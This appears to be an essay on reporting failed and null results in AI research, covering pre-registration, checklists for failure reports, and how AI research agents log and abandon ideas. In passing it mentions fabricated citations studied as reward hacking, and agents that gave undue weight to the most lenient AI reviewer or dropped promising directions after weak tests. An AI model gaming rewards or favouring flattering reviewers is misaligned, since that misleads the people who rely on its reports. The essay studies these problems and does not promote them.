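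With the failures included, it is unclear whether the model has any useful skill. Even the 31 matching answers look different, because models with different prompts or sizes agreed with each other (κ of 0.74 to 0.88) far more than with the real outcomes (κ of about 0.2). The models evidently shared ideas about what a good page looks like, but those ideas mostly did not predict what sells. Fifteen human practitioners showed the same pattern on 50 tests, with a κ of 0.53 among themselves and −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.17) against the outcomes.

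Researchers in other fields have measured this kind of selection by starting from a complete list of studies. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared published antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's files. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those 38 were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the regulator had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

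Most of the loss of null results can happen before a paper reaches a journal. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments that one American programme had approved. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up.

AI research has few complete lists to start from. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal, reports that the documentation project Evaluation Cards checked 635 benchmarks and found the pre-registration field filled in for none of them. Its author is promoting a format for such registrations and so has an interest in the gap, but it is easy to check whether the field is empty.

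### What a report of a failure should contain

Anyone thinking of trying an idea again needs to know whether the earlier failure applies to their version of it. That determines what the report must include. Squoosh's held-out test supplies most of the items:

| Item | The held-out test of June 9 |
|---|---|
| Exact claim and version | Gemini 3 Flash beats chance on tests where all its votes agree |
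| Effort and budget | About two weeks of logged attempts; roughly $0.02 per evaluation |
| Baseline and its tuning | Always picking the new version, which needs no tuning |
| Sample | 109 tests, 33 predictions; an earlier run had already scored about 103 of the tests |
| Result and interval | κ = −0.100 (−0.200 to 0.000) |
| What the test could detect | 36% to 59% power for a κ of 0.30 |
| Check that success was detectable | No positive control |
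| Deviations from the plan | None listed; the plan disclosed the earlier scoring |
| What would justify a new try | 140 to 180 unanimous predictions on unseen data that doesn't favour new versions |

The entry on effort has to cover both sides of the comparison, and the budget explains limits that might otherwise look like choices. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered a study of 23 models but ran 12, mainly because of the computing cost. The study tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more references. One prediction, that the increase would be largest for obscure but real publications, was wrong.

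Naboulsi noticed only after the analysis that using fewer models had reduced the power for that prediction from 97.5% to 73%, and to 54% after correction for multiple tests. Without this disclosure, readers would have assumed that the null result had the power of the larger study. Naboulsi then wrote a rule for adding three more of the registered models and committed to treating a null result at adequate power as evidence against the prediction. With 15 models, power rose to 83% before correction and 69% after, and the analysis again found no effect. The odds ratio for each stage of training was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, so any increase of the predicted kind is very small.

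A report should also show that the experiment could have detected a success. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots use the facts stored in their memory, and found no detectable benefit in several experiments. To check their measurements, they hid the view after the robot had seen which cup covered an object. Success fell from 94.0% to 73.5%, so the test could detect a large loss of information. When they repeated runs exactly, none of 388 outcomes in one task and none of 400 in another changed, so random variation was not hiding an effect. They caution that these checks do not prove they could have detected small effects of particular facts.

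### Excluded studies and changes of plan

Some attempts are too flawed to provide any evidence about the idea being tested. Researchers should still list them, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a study was left out because it was broken or because its result was unwelcome. Luo and colleagues include a table of excluded studies that gives the reason for each exclusion and what happened next. In one study, a clock error could have deleted new memories before the robot used them. In another, two versions of a system agreed perfectly over 1,000 episodes, but only because both lacked the component that was supposed to differ.

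They also withdrew a completed, pre-registered experiment as evidence about whether the robot uses particular facts. The experiment swapped the contents of the robot's memory and found no extra effect from changing the important fact. In a later check, the swapped content could be confirmed to have reached every decision in only 61% to 68% of attempts. The task also counted any touch of the right cup as success, even after a wrong choice. They print the withdrawn numbers, so readers can see that the result was null and that the withdrawal did not remove an inconvenient success.

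Deviations from a plan are easiest to judge when a table sets the plan beside the actual analysis. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether language models give patients less medical information than they give doctors, includes such a table. The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot. The plan also required checking the main AI grader against physicians and revising the grading prompt if they agreed too little. According to the table's last row, nobody ran this check.

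Only 7 of the 100 responses that physicians scored also had scores from the main grader. On those seven, the main grader's scores for harmful omissions averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the two physicians' scores averaged 0.14 and 0.00. The gap between patients and doctors was 0.38 points with the main grader and 0.22 with a second AI grader, which Gringras did check against physicians. The gap appears with both graders, but the smaller figure is safer to quote.

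A plain list can also work for reporting failed attempts. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used weekly forecasts of whether shares would rise or fall to study versions of Google and Alibaba models from which an outside developer had removed the tendency to refuse requests. One registered prediction was that the altered models would express low confidence, defined as 0.45 or below, less often. Hardly any model went that low, and Fafuła reports the prediction as unconfirmed. He then gives the result for a threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, at which one family of models expressed low confidence more often. Fafuła also discloses in the list that a file of words expressing doubt was created after the run, although the plan required it beforehand.

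Fafuła discarded one run because a formatting file had garbled the instructions to one model. The decision to extend the study to more companies had depended partly on that run, so Fafuła checked that the clean rerun would have led to the same decision. Researchers often forget this step, even though removing bad data from the final analysis does not undo its influence on their earlier decisions.

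Naboulsi records the date of each of 14 amendments and the evidence available at the time, so readers can distinguish changes made blind from those made after a disappointing result. One amendment concerned whether asking a model for references causes more invention than asking for a longer answer. The original plan had not specified what a negative difference would mean, and early results from another model suggested the difference might be negative. Naboulsi's first draft of a rule would have let the main theory survive any result. After that draft was rejected in two reviews, the final version treated a difference of −5 points or lower as refuting the claim that asking for references was the cause. The difference was +28 points, so the rule did not apply, but readers can see that the study could have failed.

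The last item, what would justify a new try, is the most useful to other teams. *The Life of a Negative Result* (2026), an essay on AI research agents, compares a log without it to a tombstone. It describes an AI project on the Riemann hypothesis in which all 650 ideas from the first round failed. The system kept a ledger of 106 candidates, recording the conditions under which each had failed and what would have to change before anyone reopened it. It read the ledger before starting the second round. An entry such as "Retry if the model can produce 140 unanimous predictions on new data" gives another team something to check, while "Needs more research" would not have helped.

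### Checklists and places to publish

Existing standards cover most of these items, but none was designed mainly for failed AI experiments.

| Standard or venue | What it offers for failures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT, for clinical trials | Sample-size reasoning, effect sizes with intervals, participants lost at each stage, changes after the start | How hard researchers tuned a competing method |
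| NeurIPS checklist, for a leading AI conference | Error bars, how authors chose settings, and whether failed experiments used extra computing | What the failed experiments were |
| REFORMS, for science that uses machine learning | 32 questions, including ones on leakage, uncertainty and suitable baselines | Attempts that never became a paper |
| Registered reports | A journal accepts the plan before anyone knows the result | Quick exploratory work |
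| Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP | A place to publish failures in language technology since 2020 | Failures that authors don't write up |

The NeurIPS item is a good start because it covers the computing used by failed runs. But a team can satisfy it with one sentence about total computing, from which a reader would learn nothing about the nine ideas that Squoosh tried over two days in May.

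Registered reports change the incentive most directly, since a null result can no longer prevent publication. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that the hypotheses in ordinary papers are right 96% of the time.

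Registration alone doesn't guarantee honest reporting. *Preregistration Works*, a study of animal research, found better reporting among registered studies, but 28.2% of the answers it compared were inconsistent between plan and paper, and undisclosed deviations were common. Someone has to compare the plan with the paper, which is much easier when the authors supply a table like Gringras's.

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for evaluations of all kinds, including safety tests. It has six phases:

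1. Set the purpose of the evaluation and the criteria for success.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and deposit it in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run pilots, then collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and investigate anything unusual.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every deviation and file the final report next to the plan.

Teams may return to an earlier phase, but the dated plan lets others see what they changed. The proposal is aimed partly at AI developers, who rarely explain in their published safety documents why they include some tests and leave out others, or whether they ran tests they did not report. A developer that registered every safety evaluation would have to account for any it left unpublished.

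The protocol itself is untested. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, five that apply it retrospectively to existing studies and one that is hypothetical. These cases show that the forms can be filled in, but not that evaluators who use them produce more reliable results or publish more failures.

### AI agents that discard ideas too early

Automated research makes good records more important, because an agent can run more experiments in a week than a person could write up in a year. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company Prime Intellect gave 18 AI models the same research problem. Each agent received a script that trains a small language model and had to make the model reach the same quality in fewer training steps, without internet access. Across 153 runs, the best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reduced the step count from 3,290 to 2,726. The best human claim was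 2,600, so the agent closed 82% of the gap.

Most of the models had similar ideas, and in Prime Intellect's judgement they differed mainly in how they ran experiments and interpreted the results. Weaker ones abandoned a whole family of methods after one training run, or took a crash as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 gave up a useful technique twice because of errors in its own code. If it had logged these attempts as "technique tested, no gain", both entries would have misled the next researcher about whether the technique worked.

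Stronger agents treated a failure as a fact about one setup. They repeated borderline experiments three times and retested old failures when the rest of the setup had changed. Claude Opus 5 retested a setting that had not helped before and set a new record with it. Kimi K3 removed two components that had once helped but had become useless after another change. Fable 5 tested changes in pairs when each change alone had made things worse, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

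Retesting an idea gives it more chances to win by luck. Prime Intellect guarded against this by requiring eight fresh training runs for each record, with a threshold that a recipe with no real improvement would pass about once in a thousand tries. This strict final check made it fairly safe for the agents to retry old ideas freely.

Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of how much results vary by chance, which was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. This doesn't show that measuring the variation improved results, because more capable models may be more likely both to measure it and to find better methods.

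The ranking also calls for caution. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising. *The Life of a Negative Result* notes that two runs of the same model could differ by 40 to 54 steps, while 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbouring models were no larger than 54. Most of the exact places are therefore not believable, though the broad differences between models are. Readers can check this because Prime Intellect published the records of every run, not just the best.

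Agents have more trouble when they have no score to measure their progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which two agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers and several days to write their own. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed directions that the experts found impressive, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. According to R&D World, they had spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers and cited it in their final reports.

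Two papers are a small sample, although *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports the same failures with a second model and a different set-up. The team released the logs, and a person could usefully reopen the abandoned directions in them. Each one stopped because of weak data, so the reason to try again is already clear.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report all four of their attempts to have AI agents write a research paper from start to finish. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper whose main contribution was a negative result, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it. If they had reported only that paper, their success rate would have looked like 100% instead of 25%. Their post of the same name adds that people had to choose the ideas and tone down overoptimistic claims.

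### Cost, poor-quality nulls and dangerous details

A short log addresses the first objection to reporting every failed attempt, which is the work involved. Researchers who write a paper about every failed idea will have little time for new ones. Squoosh's log has one line per experiment, each backed by a longer document, and that is enough to show how many attempts came before a success. A full report is worth writing when the experiment was registered, expensive or likely to discourage others. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest planning with a quick first pass through the early phases of PREP-Eval before a full one. AI agents already save their code and results, so a basic log takes them almost no extra work.

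A more serious worry is that researchers will publish many bad null results. A bug, a careless prompt and a false theory can all produce the same disappointing number, and a published failure may stop others from trying something that works. Grok 4.5's two errors show how easily this could happen. It is better to label such failures properly than to leave them out of the record, because other teams will unknowingly repeat mistakes that aren't recorded. A null result without a positive control or a smallest detectable effect should count as inconclusive, and a search for "failed" ideas should not return it as evidence against one. Small inconclusive studies can still be useful when combined, provided researchers publish both the favourable and unfavourable ones.

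Some failures contain information that could help someone do harm. A report on why novices could not complete a step in making a virus may help the next novice complete it. In such cases, the public record can be much shorter than the private one. It could give the date, the general claim, the sample size, the interval and the verdict, while a government institute or another trusted body holds the methods. Under PREP-Eval, teams can already register a plan privately and share it only with a review board or a secure third party.

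Developers can also publish a hash of a private plan. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later receives the plan can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. Naboulsi used hashes for the 900 test questions, which are less dangerous to reveal. Most of them remain private so that future models don't learn them in training.

A hash cannot stop a company from registering many private plans and revealing only the one that succeeded. The body that holds the plans should therefore publish how many it has received from each company and how many still have no reported result. Outsiders could then see when a company had left failures out, without learning anything about how to make a weapon.
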